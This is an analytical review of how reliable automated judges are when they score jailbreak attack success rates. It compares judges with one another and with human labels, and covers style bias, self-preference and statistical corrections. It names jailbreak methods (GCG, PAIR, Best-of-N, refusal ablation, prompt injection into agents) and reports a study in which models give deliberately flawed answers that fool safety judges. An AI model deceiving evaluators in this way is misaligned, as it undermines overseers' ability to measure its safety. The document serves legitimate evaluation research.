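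The overall ranking of the judges is more reliable. Suppose the verifier is wrong on 7% of responses in the 22 categories. In the worst case for Grok's lead, Grok agreed with the verifier on all of those responses and the default judges disagreed with it on all of them. Grok's true accuracy would then be 82% and the default judges' 79%, so Grok would still lead, but by 3 points instead of the reported 17. The verifier and Grok are both large language models and may share errors, so the true gap is probably smaller than the reported one.

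The paper's most quoted figure is that ASRs can vary by up to ±33% depending on the judge. Erez and colleagues calculated each range by adding and subtracting Grok's disagreement rate with the verifier from the ASR, and in an appendix they call these ranges confidence intervals. For Topic, the accuracy in the table implies ±40 points, more than the stated maximum. Each range is a limit on how far apart the two judges' ASRs could be, which they would reach only if every disagreement went in the same direction. Unlike a confidence interval, it has no stated probability and does not narrow with more responses. With an ASR of 10%, a range of ±40 points would extend to −30%. Since both judges marked the same responses, subtracting one ASR from the other would have given the actual difference.

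### Where definitions of harm come from

Two judges can both work as intended and still disagree because they use different definitions of harm. Wan and colleagues examined where these definitions come from in a review of 76 red-teaming papers, chosen from 433 candidates in six collections of computer science papers. Only five papers developed their own definition. Another 23 adopted one from earlier work, 18 relied on whatever the judge model had learned to treat as harmful, and 23 gave none. Fifty-three papers also took the range of harms they tested from an existing source.

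Sixty-six of the papers report an attack success rate (ASR), so a reader often has to look up another paper or a judge's instructions to learn what counts as a success. The review covers papers that describe their work as red teaming, so it probably misses many jailbreak studies and company reports. Only one person initially coded each paper, although the two authors then checked the codes together.

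The borrowed instructions vary widely. In one set, a model rates the harmfulness of a text from 1 to 5 without seeing the original request or any criteria. Another lists 14 kinds of harm but calls for five scores. Under a third, a response counts only if it is an unambiguous and more than minimal instance of the requested behaviour, and a response to a programming request must include actual code.

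### Eight judges on 2,080 responses

To see how much these choices affect results, Wan and colleagues ran two attacks on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with all 520 AdvBench behaviours. One was GCG. The other, refusal-direction ablation, alters the model itself by removing an internal pattern associated with refusing. Together they produced 2,080 responses, and the eight judges marked every one. Four of the judges were GPT-4o with different instructions. The human labels cover the 1,040 GCG responses, on which the results were as follows:

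| Judge | ASR, Llama 2 | ASR, Llama 3 | Missed successes (of 48) | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | | |
| Word matching | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes/no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
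| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale, criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes/no, criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

The ASRs run from 1.9% to 7.7%, a fourfold difference. The judges were unanimous on 928 of the 1,040 responses, but 918 of those were attacks they all marked as failures, mostly easy cases. They split on the other 112, which include 39 of the 48 labelled successes, or about four in five.

GPT-4o, when given criteria and asked for a yes/no answer, agreed most closely with the human labels, with a kappa of 0.81. OpenAI's moderation service agreed least, with a kappa of 0.21. Wan and colleagues left out a ninth judge, a classifier for toxic language, after it flagged only three responses, none of which was labelled a successful attack. Such a classifier can miss harmful responses, such as instructions for a crime, when they are politely worded.

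A judge that returns a grade also needs a cutoff for success, and the cutoff can matter as much as the judge. On the 1–5 scale, counting every grade of 3 or more as a success gives an ASR of 4.6%. Counting only a 5, as some papers do, lowers the ASR to 1.3% and kappa from 0.65 to 0.31, using the same grades. The cutoff made little difference for the judge with the 0–10 scale, whose ASR stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% because most of its grades were close to 0 or 10.

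Two of the judges would lead to opposite conclusions about which model is safer. The HarmBench classifier gives Llama 2 a higher ASR than Llama 3 (4.4% against 1.9%), while OpenAI's moderation service gives Llama 3 the higher ASR (7.7% against 3.5%). The human labels show almost no difference, and the other six judges put the models within one percentage point of each other. After correcting for multiple comparisons, only the moderation service's difference is statistically significant, and it comes from false positives on Llama 3.

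The disagreement can be much larger where successes are common. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares a trained classifier with three prompted judges on 596 human-labelled responses from HarmBench. The classifier had a true positive rate of 97% and a precision of 84%. The prompted judges had similar precision, between 81% and 94%, but their true positive rates ranged from 6% to 65%. Dividing a judge's true positive rate by its precision gives the ratio of its ASR to the human ASR. The classifier therefore overstated the human ASR by about 17%, while the worst prompted judge reported at most 7% of the human ASR, so the classifier counted more than fifteen times as many successes as that judge.

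### Telling definitions from errors

Some of this disagreement reflects a legitimate choice about what counts as a successful attack. Wan and colleagues distinguish whether a response does what the request asked from whether it could cause harm, and they weigh the two according to severity when labelling responses. For weapons or hacking, a response with steps towards the goal counts as a success even if the steps would not work. For fake news, the text must plausibly do harm, so obvious jokes do not count. When a model agreed to explain how to make a bomb and then gave a recipe for a sauce, they labelled the attack a failure.

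In another case, Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and the moderation service flagged the story for violence, whereas the HarmBench classifier and GPT-4o with yes/no criteria treated it as parody. A tester could reasonably count the story as a successful attack when measuring whether the model obeys such requests, but not when measuring whether it spreads misinformation.

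*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), which examines how many refusals a safety filter adds, reports a similar disagreement over code. Its four judges evaluated the same stored responses and differed on programs that had a working structure but lacked the harmful part. Whether such a program counts as a success depends on what the tester wants to measure, so more accurate judging would not settle the question.

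Some of the moderation service's disagreements with the human labels follow from its definition, and others are errors. The service has no category for misinformation, which explains why it missed 23 of the 35 successes it failed to flag. It also flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the human labels mark as unsuccessful. Word matching identified 32 of these as refusals, which no sensible definition of a successful attack would include.

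The HarmBench classifier is a less clear case. It missed 16 of the 26 labelled successes on Llama 3, and 14 of those 16 were responses to requests such as fake news or fake reviews. Its definition requires an unambiguous instance of the behaviour, which might exclude some of them. But GPT-4o with yes/no criteria applies a similar definition and missed only nine successes across both models. The classifier also read only the first 1,500 characters of each response. Its strict definition is therefore unlikely to explain all of its misses.

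The judging method affects results even when the underlying model is the same. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) tested six ways of judging responses, most of which used the same language model, and found that their agreement with human labels differed substantially. To identify its judge, a paper therefore has to describe the judging method as well as name the model.

Nobody has measured how much of the disagreement comes from different definitions and how much from errors. Wan and colleagues' labels cannot be used to measure this, because one person assigned them all using one definition. That person also had trouble judging some responses, such as false claims about the history of an unfamiliar country.

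### Which comparisons survive a change of judge

Despite their disagreements, the eight judges ranked the two attacks in the same order. On Llama 3, the ASR for refusal-direction ablation exceeded that for GCG by 58 points according to the moderation service and by 91 points according to GPT-4o with the 0–10 scale. The gap between the attacks was too large for the judges' errors to reverse, whereas the two models were less than one point apart according to the human labels. The size of the attack gap remains uncertain because Wan and colleagues did not label the ablation responses by hand. They also ran GCG with less computation than its inventors used, so its low ASR here does not show how it would perform with the original amount.

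Rankings of many models also tend to be broadly similar across judges. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) reports ASRs for 79 models, based on 38,947 responses scored by a keyword rule and by GPT-4o-mini. The keyword rule gave higher ASRs, but the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.87, where 1 means an identical order. The paper concludes that its results based on rankings do not depend on the judge. That conclusion is fair for broad patterns across all 79 models, but less reliable for a choice between two particular models, because a correlation of 0.87 typically means that the judges order roughly one pair in six differently.

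Rankings can also reverse when the differences are larger. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results by Andriushchenko and colleagues for one attack on two Anthropic models. With a rule-based judge, the ASR was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, it was 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet, so Haiku went from looking safer than Sonnet to looking less safe. In another example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the PAP attack had an ASR of zero on every model tested when judged by AdvBench's word matching, but up to 43% on GPT models with a different judge.

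Comparisons between attacks are especially unreliable when each attack comes with its own judge. *MT-JailBench* (2026) examines attacks that span several conversation turns, where a model may refuse the final request after giving away useful details earlier. It compares each attack's ASR under its own judge with its ASR when three judges must all agree. Requiring unanimity naturally lowers scores, but it lowered some far more than others. Scores fell most for FITD and CoA, the two attacks with the most permissive yes/no judges, so part of their apparent strength came from those judges.

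Using one judge throughout removes that problem but not others. *0%, 45%, or 99%* warns readers against comparing its absolute ASRs with those of other papers, but it treats its main results as unaffected by the judges' disagreements, because each one compares the same prompt under two conditions with the same judge. This holds only if the judge's error rates are the same in both conditions. They may differ if, for example, one condition leads the target model to answer in a different style.

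## How a response's style or origin sways the judge

A judge's error rates can depend on the style of a response as well as its substance. Researchers measure this by changing the wording or format while keeping the judge and the substance fixed. For example, a judge that marks a plain recipe for onion soup as a success should also mark the same recipe as a success when it is written as a story about a grandmother cooking.

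Red-teaming tools are exposed to this problem because different attacks elicit responses in different styles. An attack that wraps its request in a story will often get a story back. Chouldechova and colleagues note that attacks such as GCG, which add strings of nonsense to a prompt, may elicit more made-up responses, which common judges tend to mark as successes.

### The same content in another style

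Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 human-labelled responses from JailbreakBench, half of them harmful. A language model, Mistral Nemo, rewrote each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. New human labels for the rewritten versions matched the old ones at least 99% of the time. Four open-source safety judges then marked every version. The table gives their false negative rates, the share of the 50 harmful responses that each judge missed:

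| Judge | Original | List | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

The paper's headline figure, a rise of up to 0.24, comes from the HarmBench classifier's result on stories, where it missed 18 harmful responses instead of 6. That change is too large to put down to chance, but it is not typical, since eight of the twelve changes are 0.02 or less, which is at most one response.

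The HarmBench classifier also had a lower false positive rate on stories (14%, against 22% on the original responses), so both changes lowered its ASR. On this half-harmful set, its ASR would be 55% for the original responses and 39% for the stories. Two target models that gave the same content could therefore score 16 points apart because one wrote it as a story.

Rewriting a response as a story may make its instructions vaguer, which a label of "harmful" or "harmless" does not record. Some of the HarmBench classifier's misses may therefore come from its strict definition of success.

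In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges on 600 JailbreakBench responses, half of them refusals. They left each response unchanged and added a fixed piece of text before or after it. Additions that changed only the tone, such as a disclaimer or moralising, flipped 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's. The figure was 0.6% or less for the other language-model judges. GPT-4o-mini changed 0.5% of its verdicts when given the same text again, so the effect of tone on it is small but probably real.

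Tone sometimes made a judge stricter. When responses began with a disclaimer, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught ten harmful ones that it had missed without the disclaimer, and it still caught all the others it had caught before. This shift was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, while no shift towards leniency from tone alone was significant. However, Eiras and colleagues found that text deliberately written to mislead a judge could make one judge miss every harmful response.

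### What an apology does

Models usually apologise when they refuse, so an apology is a clue that a response is safe. A judge that relied on this clue could agree well with human labels without assessing the content. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested for this with 11 judges from five model families, using 2,303 pairs of responses to 576 prompts on topics such as self-harm and misinformation. The judges picked the safer response in each pair or called a tie.

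One test paired each response with a copy that differed only in opening with an apology, so the right answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo nearly always chose the version with the apology, which is the basis for the paper's statement that apologies can skew preferences by up to 98% (its results table lists 97%). The figure is a net win rate, which runs from −100% to 100%, with 0 meaning no preference. The median across the 11 judges was 48%. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, while its smaller relative Command R preferred the version without the apology by 49%.

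Near-identical pairs exaggerate the effect, because only the apology could break the tie. In the other test, which was closer to real use, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant paired responses from two different models and added an apology to all of one model's responses to see how much its win rate changed. The largest shift was 15 points, again for GPT-4 Turbo, and the median was 6. Rerunning a judge changed win rates by less than 1 point, so most of these shifts are not noise.

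The other style changes mattered less in the realistic test. Longer wording and a closing offer of help moved win rates by 2 points or less, and a fake citation lowered them by up to 8. Swapping the order of the two responses had the largest effect, up to 29 points, but this bias doesn't apply to most red-teaming judges because they see one response at a time.

The 98% and the 15 points both describe choices between two responses, not errors in an ASR. A judge can prefer the apologetic version of a harmful response while still marking both versions as harmful. Zhou and colleagues' flip rates are a better guide to the effect on an ASR, and for tone alone they are far smaller.

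### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's leniency towards responses from its own model, and family preference is the same leniency towards related models. Both are hard to separate from a preference for a style, because each model's responses have their own style. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) examines response style and the judge's later training data as influences on self-preference.

How often a judge picks its own responses can overstate its bias toward them, because a good model's responses should often win. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model that always beats a much weaker one can prefer its own response every time and be right.

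Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to remove quality from the comparison. Twenty models answered 100 everyday questions, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models. It saw each pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if it was the same both times. The measure of bias is

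β = ρ − ρ₀

where ρ is how often the judge chose its own answer and ρ₀ is how often it chose a given answer when neither was its own. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest value. It chose its own answers 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, so β was 0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, −0.23, because it chose its own answers only 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. The direction of the bias also varied among the thirteen models that could pick the better answer at least 80% of the time when the difference was large. Six of these favoured their own answers by more than 0.08, four favoured others' by more than 0.08, and three fell in between.

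The subtraction does not remove general preferences, such as one for long answers, although Yang and colleagues present it as doing so. The baseline counts every pair from both sides, so it depends only on how often the judge's choice stays the same when the order changes. A judge that favors long answers and also writes them would still get a positive β. The definition of equal quality is also loose, since GPT-5 and Gemini differed by more than 0.25 points on about half of the answers. The breakdown by task type is unusable because two tables give different values for the same models. For text generation, Gemma 3 27B has −0.12 in one and +0.12 in the other.

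Other studies disagree about whether judges favour or penalise their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, and each favoured its own. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher, out of eight, than the other judges did. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured themselves, while Llama 3 8B did the reverse. Claude models therefore appear on both sides, although the versions, tasks and measures differ. A tester cannot infer the direction of a judge's bias from its maker.

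Clear criteria only partly reduce judges' bias towards their own responses. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that most judges showed this bias even when they checked code against objective criteria, though it was much stronger when they chose between two responses. Most red-teaming judges assess single responses against instructions, so figures like Yang and colleagues' probably overstate their self-preference.

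### One family as attacker, target and judge

In red-teaming, the effect of a judge's leniency towards a related model also depends on that model's role. Leniency towards the target lowers the ASR because the judge marks harmful responses as safe, while leniency towards the attacker raises the ASR because the judge counts failed attacks as successes. If one model family supplies the attacker, the target and the judge, the two effects can partly or fully cancel out.

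A judge may also miss the same harm as the target because both have the same blind spots, even if it doesn't favour the target's responses. Models may also judge their own failures more harshly than those of other models. *ADVERSA* (2026), which used three models as both targets and judges, calls the direction of any bias an open question, and its 15 conversations were too few to answer it.

Dingeto and Leeney (2026), in *AgentRedBench*, ran a larger check. Their benchmark tests agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email, by planting instructions in the material that the agents read. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the attacks and judged the results. For the check, they took 178 attempts in which Haiku was the target as well, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judge the stored records again. Counting partial successes as harm, the verdicts were:

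| | GPT-5.4: harm | GPT-5.4: no harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku: harm | 89 | 3 | 92 |
| Haiku: no harm | 11 | 75 | 86 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 178 |

The judges agreed on 92.1% of the attempts, with a kappa of 0.84. In 11 of the 14 disagreements, only GPT-5.4 found harm. Dingeto and Leeney call this the opposite of self-preference and conclude that Haiku's double role did not inflate the ASR.

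The count in the top right is only 3, so Haiku was not crediting its own attacks with many successes that an outside judge would reject. On these attempts the ASR is 52% with Haiku as the judge and 56% with GPT-5.4, so the choice between them matters little.

The 11-to-3 split between the judges does not rule out self-preference. Haiku was also the target, and a judge biased toward its own model would produce the same pattern of extra "no harm" verdicts. The evidence for the pattern is also weak. If the judges were equally strict, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 6% of the time. GPT-5.4 called all 11 cases partial successes, and if only full successes count, the direction reverses, with Haiku finding 65 and GPT-5.4 finding 62.

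The check also had no human labels, so it could not expose errors that the two models share. Because the sample had only one target, it also cannot show whether Haiku treats Anthropic's models differently from OpenAI's or Google's. A ranking of eight targets from the three companies depends on Haiku treating them alike.

Testing whether a judge favours its own model family requires several judges and several targets. *INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark of planted instructions, had judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google score the same 2,996 records. For agents built on GPT models, the attack success rate was 1.0 point lower when GPT-4o-mini judged than the average from the other two judges. For all other agents, it was 1.5 points higher. Subtracting one difference from the other removes GPT-4o-mini's general strictness and leaves 2.4 points (calculated before rounding) of leniency towards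 its own family. Some of that may be noise, since GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict both times on only 90% of the records it judged twice.

Two other safety benchmarks found no clear self-preference. *VirtualCrime* (2026), in which models play criminals in a simulation, compared four judges on eight models. Results for the five pairings of a judge with a model from the same company fell within the range of the other 27. *CAREBench* (2026), on child safety, found no strong tendency for judges to report fewer failures for models in their own family.

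The effects measured in safety testing so far are therefore small, but even a small effect can decide a close ranking. In AgentRedBench, a leniency of 2.4 points would not change the order of Claude Sonnet 4.6, with an ASR of 32%, and Gemini 3 Flash, with 81%. Haiku's own ASR was 79.5%, in the middle of a group of Gemini models that ran from 78.6% to 81.4%. If Haiku was that lenient towards itself, its corrected ASR would be 81.9%, which would move it below all of them to the bottom of the ranking.

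## Audits of judges against human labels

Comparing judges with one another cannot reveal an error that they all make, so people have to read the responses to find it. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, describe an attack that only translated requests into Scots Gaelic and had a published ASR of 43% on GPT-4. When they tried to reproduce the result, most of the responses were vacuous or incoherent. These were empty successes, which the scoring counted even though they gave an attacker nothing useful.

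To see how common the problem was, Souly and colleagues ran 17 attacks on four target models with 60 requests. Few attacks worked on the three models with safety training, so they included Dolphin, a model trained to comply with everything, as the fourth. Five hired labellers rated each of 1,361 responses from 1 to 5, and the median, rescaled to 0–1, became the human score. The table compares several judges with these scores. Its last column shows how well each judge's ranking of the attacks on GPT-3.5 matched the human ranking, from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (identical order).

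| Judge | Average score minus human score | Match with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| Prompted judge that looks for refusals | +0.35 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| PAIR's judge | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, prompted | +0.01 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, trained classifier | −0.02 | 0.90 |

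Word matching overstated the scores and also tended to rank the weaker attacks higher. The published error figures imply that people rated about three-quarters of the responses as completely harmless. Word matching marked about 65% of those as successes, and the HarmBench classifier about 4%.

The StrongREJECT judge is a language model that decides whether the response is a refusal, then grades how specific and how convincing it is. With the grades rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

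score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A response that is neither specific nor convincing scores 0, the same as a refusal. Souly and colleagues also trained a small classifier to reproduce these scores using little compute.

The comparison somewhat favours StrongREJECT, because the labellers rated how useful each response would be to an attacker, which is what StrongREJECT was designed to measure. PAIR's judge, for example, assesses whether a response violates ethical, legal or safety guidelines, so part of its apparent bias is a difference in definition. The HarmBench classifier is a fairer comparison, and it did almost as well as StrongREJECT.

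Souly and colleagues explain empty successes by arguing that attacks can make a model less able to answer as well as less likely to refuse. They applied 37 attacks to harmful requests given to Dolphin, which complies with such requests without an attack, and to ordinary exam questions given to GPT-4o. The attacks that best suppressed refusals in safety-trained models tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers and GPT-4o's exam scores. Part of this pattern may come from the measurement, because they counted refusals by word matching, and incoherent answers also contain few refusal phrases.

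Some attacks do not have this side effect. PAIR and PAP, which use a second model to write the prompts, did well even by the StrongREJECT score. Taking the highest-scoring of the 37 attacks for each request gave average scores of 0.95 or more on all three safety-trained models. These averages are probably too high, because choosing the highest of 37 scores also selects for the judge's false positives.

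### Detailed answers that are wrong

A response can be specific and convincing but still wrong. In 2024, *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* proposed separate checks for whether a response is factually accurate, would work, is relevant and is toxic. Most judges combine some of these questions in one verdict and leave out others.

Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, measured how much judges' verdicts depend on factual accuracy. They wrote 50 harmful questions and answers based on real criminal knowledge, then replaced a growing share of the facts with false ones while keeping the malicious tone. Four language models judged the answers, each using five published sets of judging instructions. Replacing 25% to 75% of the facts only slightly lowered the share of answers marked as successful attacks.

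With all the facts replaced, the 20 combinations of model and instructions still marked an average of 76% of answers as successes. With JailbreakBench's instructions, every model marked 98% to 100% as successes. One combination marked none, but this alone does not show that it is a good judge, since a judge that never marks any answer as a success would get the same result.

These judges may not have known enough to notice the errors. Yan and colleagues also tested the same four models on true-or-false statements about drugs, weapons and fraud. The models were right only 62% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge that knows so little has to rely on other clues, such as tone. Newer models may know more. The researchers made the altered answers by hand, so the 76% measures how judges treat such answers, not how often real attacks produce them.

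Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, found that some models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but are deliberately flawed. The researchers told more than 80 models that they could not be honest, helpful and harmless all at once, and made them choose which to give up. Many gave up honesty, but even models from the same company differed. Grok 3 rarely gave it up, while Grok 4 often did.

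Panfilov and colleagues asked models to write flawed answers of this kind, removed any refusals and gave the rest to judges. The answers fooled every judge that read only the output, including StrongREJECT's instructions run on GPT-5-mini. More capable target models wrote more convincing fakes and so received higher ASRs. Llama Guard appeared hardest to fool, but only because it also misses many truly harmful responses. A simple classifier did much better, but it needs access to the target model's internal activations.

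Because the researchers asked for the fakes, the test shows that judges fail to recognise them, but not how common they are. Even so, if one target model fakes its answers and another does not, a judge will have different false positive rates for the two, which can reverse their ranking.

Developers may cause this difference deliberately. In *Training with Honeypots*, Pandey, Jin and colleagues (2026) train models to produce nonsense if an attack gets past their safeguards. In one example, a request for help with hate mail gets advice about invisible stamps that exist only on Tuesdays. StrongREJECT, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and WildGuard all marked this response as harmful, although a person did not. The team has released 5,000 such responses, most of which current judges misclassify. An ASR from one of these judges would understate how much the training had helped.

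### What the coin-flip audit measured

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the largest of these audits, Schwinn and colleagues (ICML 2026) write that judges in adversarial tests perform "only slightly better than a random coin-flip" on average.

Schwinn and colleagues randomly sampled 100 behaviours from HarmBench and ran five attacks on four open models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 27B and Qwen 3 32B. One attack sent the request unaltered, many times if necessary. The others were PAIR, GCG, a version of GCG that uses a judge's score in its search, and Best-of-N, which randomly changes characters in the request and tries up to 10,000 times.

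People then labelled 6,642 responses. Schwinn and colleagues labelled 2,370 themselves and used the labelling company Labelbox for the other 4,272. Labels ran from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or higher counted as harmful. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the outside labels, they agreed with them 95% of the time on whether the response was harmful.

The trained StrongREJECT classifier first scored every response, and people labelled only those that scored above 0.5 rather than a random sample. Labelling the rest would have spent most of the budget on obvious refusals.

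Of the labelled responses, 1,437 were harmful and 5,205 harmless, so about four in five of the responses that StrongREJECT flagged were harmless by the human labels. The March 2026 preprint reports 78% as harmful and 22% as harmless, but the counts mean that 22% were harmful. The preprint also reports that the number of responses falls from level 1 to level 5, which fits the counts. The scale has no level for incoherent or irrelevant text, so some of the level 1 responses may be this kind of text rather than refusals.

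For the main accuracy figures, Schwinn and colleagues selected 2,746 responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of attack and target model. A judge that marks everything as harmful would therefore be right 50% of the time. They tested four judges on this set: the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge.

Judge accuracy depended on the attack, the target model and the topic, and these factors interacted. With unaltered requests, for instance, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses and 58% of Gemma 27B's. The two smaller models were slightly harder to judge than the larger ones. Schwinn and colleagues attribute such failures partly to attacks that distort a model's output, but Llama's responses to unaltered requests, which contain no attack text, were among the hardest to judge.

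A judge might do badly only because its cutoff for harm is in the wrong place. To rule this out, Schwinn and colleagues also report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen harmful response higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5. On Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 for the version of GCG guided by a judge to 0.64 for ordinary GCG, too low for any cutoff to make its verdicts reliable.

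### Does near-chance accuracy apply to all responses?

Labeling only the responses a judge has flagged makes the test much harder than ordinary use. Suppose a tool collects 10,000 responses, of which 100 are harmful. A judge catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 297 (3%) of the 9,900 harmless ones, so its accuracy on the whole set is 97%. But if people label only the 387 flagged responses, they will find that 23% are harmful.

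An audit might test a second judge on the 90 harmful responses and 90 of the harmless ones from the flagged set. If this judge always gives the same verdicts as the first, it will mark all 180 as harmful and be right half the time, even though it is 97% accurate on everything the tool collected.

The filter can explain the low AUROC values, but rebalancing cannot, because AUROC does not depend on the balance between harmful and harmless responses. The filter removed the responses that StrongREJECT classified as safe, including most of the plain refusals, which are the easiest for any judge to tell from harmful responses. The remaining responses differ less in the clues StrongREJECT uses, so a judge that relies on the same clues has more difficulty telling which are harmful.

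Results from other samples fit this explanation. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* includes a set of 400 labelled responses that still contains refusals. On that set, the HarmBench classifier agreed with people 88% of the time. JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and grades the answer to each, was the best of the six methods at 92%.

A second set in that comparison contains 330 responses from GPT-4o mini, none of them refusals. JailbreakBench's instructions still gave the right verdict on 85.5% of these, but their precision was 65%. The published percentages correspond to 55 true successes, 30 false ones and 18 missed, so the judge would report 85 successes where people found 73. JADES did better here too, with a false positive rate of 3.9%. However, each set came from the developers of one of the six methods, who may have built the same idea of success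 into both the set and their method.

The coin-flip audit still reveals a serious problem, because flagged responses make up the ASR. In the example above, the judge is 97% accurate but would report an ASR per attempt of 3.9% when the true figure is 1%. The audit cannot provide an accuracy figure for all outputs or the number of harmful responses that the StrongREJECT filter missed.

### Multiplying the ASR by precision

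Schwinn and colleagues use their labels to correct attack success rates:

corrected ASR = reported ASR × precision

In their main example, Best-of-N falls from the highest ASR of the attacks to the lowest. A large fall is plausible because this attack makes the most attempts, but its exact rank is less certain.

The correction works when each successful behaviour has one flagged response. Precision is then the probability that the success is real. But if a behaviour has several flagged responses, only one of them has to be real. With precision q and k flagged responses whose errors are independent, the probability of at least one real success is

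1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If a judge's precision is 20% and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one flagged response is a true success is 20% for one flagged response, 49% for three and 89% for ten. Multiplying the measured attack success rate (ASR) by 20% would therefore understate the true ASR when there are three or ten flagged responses. Correlation between the errors makes the understatement smaller and also slows the accumulation of false positives over repeated tries.

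The corrected ASR can also be too low or too high when some behaviours have more flagged responses than others. Suppose an attack gets at least one flagged response for each of ten behaviours, so its uncorrected ASR is 100%. Nine behaviours have one flagged response each, all correctly flagged, and the tenth has 91, all wrongly flagged. Precision across the 100 responses is 9%, so the corrected ASR is 9%, although the attack succeeded on nine of the ten behaviours. If the nine single responses are wrongly flagged and the 91 are correctly flagged, the corrected ASR is 91% and the true one is 10%.

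Schwinn and colleagues' audit includes a better approach to the same problem. They estimate the probability that at least one of N flagged responses is harmful, and they recommend collecting several flagged responses per behaviour instead of stopping at the first. For Best-of-N, a single flagged response is weak evidence of a real success. More responses help only if they differ enough for the judge to make different errors. Neither method accounts for harmful responses that the judge missed.

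The audit also tracked attacks as their search progressed. Human ratings of how harmful the flagged responses were stayed roughly level, and the judges became no more accurate. Schwinn and colleagues conclude that attacks do not consistently make outputs more harmful as they progress. The filter limits this conclusion, as their appendix partly acknowledges. An attack could increase harmful responses from one to twenty per hundred attempts without changing the average harmfulness of the responses that StrongREJECT flags.

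The audit also cannot cleanly separate attacks that use a judge's feedback from those that do not. It describes PAIR as refining its prompts with feedback from a safety judge, then lists it among the attacks that work without such feedback. The first description matches the original PAIR, but the audit may have used a different set-up.

### Judges that agree and are wrong

A tester without human labels might trust a verdict more when several judges share it. Schwinn and colleagues tested this with a concordance score. If p is the share of judges that mark a response as harmful, the score is

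S = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where a term with p or 1 − p equal to zero counts as zero. Four judges who all agree give a score of 1, a three-to-one split gives 0.19 and an even split gives 0. For some behaviours the average was close to 1 and the judges were still mostly wrong. Averaging the judges' scores did not produce a clear correlation with the human ratings either.

JudgeStressTest is also built from shared errors. It contains 971 responses from a balanced sample on which at most one of the four judges was right. If that sample was the same 2,746 responses, the set makes up 35% of it. Four judges with independent errors and an accuracy of 55% would do this badly on only 24% of responses. To check that the difficulty was not particular to these judges, Schwinn and colleagues left out one judge at a time and tested it on the responses that all the others had got wrong. One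 left-out judge's accuracy fell from 54% overall to 17% on these responses. JudgeStressTest can show whether a new judge repeats old mistakes, but accuracy on it is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary responses, because it includes only those that most of the four judges got wrong.

The second dataset, ReliableBench, keeps the 41 behaviours out of 100 on which the judges were most accurate. Selecting these behaviours raises average accuracy on this difficult sample to 70%, up from 57% according to the preprint's text or 53% according to a caption. Some of the gain is probably luck, because Schwinn and colleagues used the same labels to choose the behaviours and measure the improvement. With about 27 responses per behaviour, choosing the best 41 would raise the average by roughly 5 to 9 points even if all 100 were equally hard to judge.

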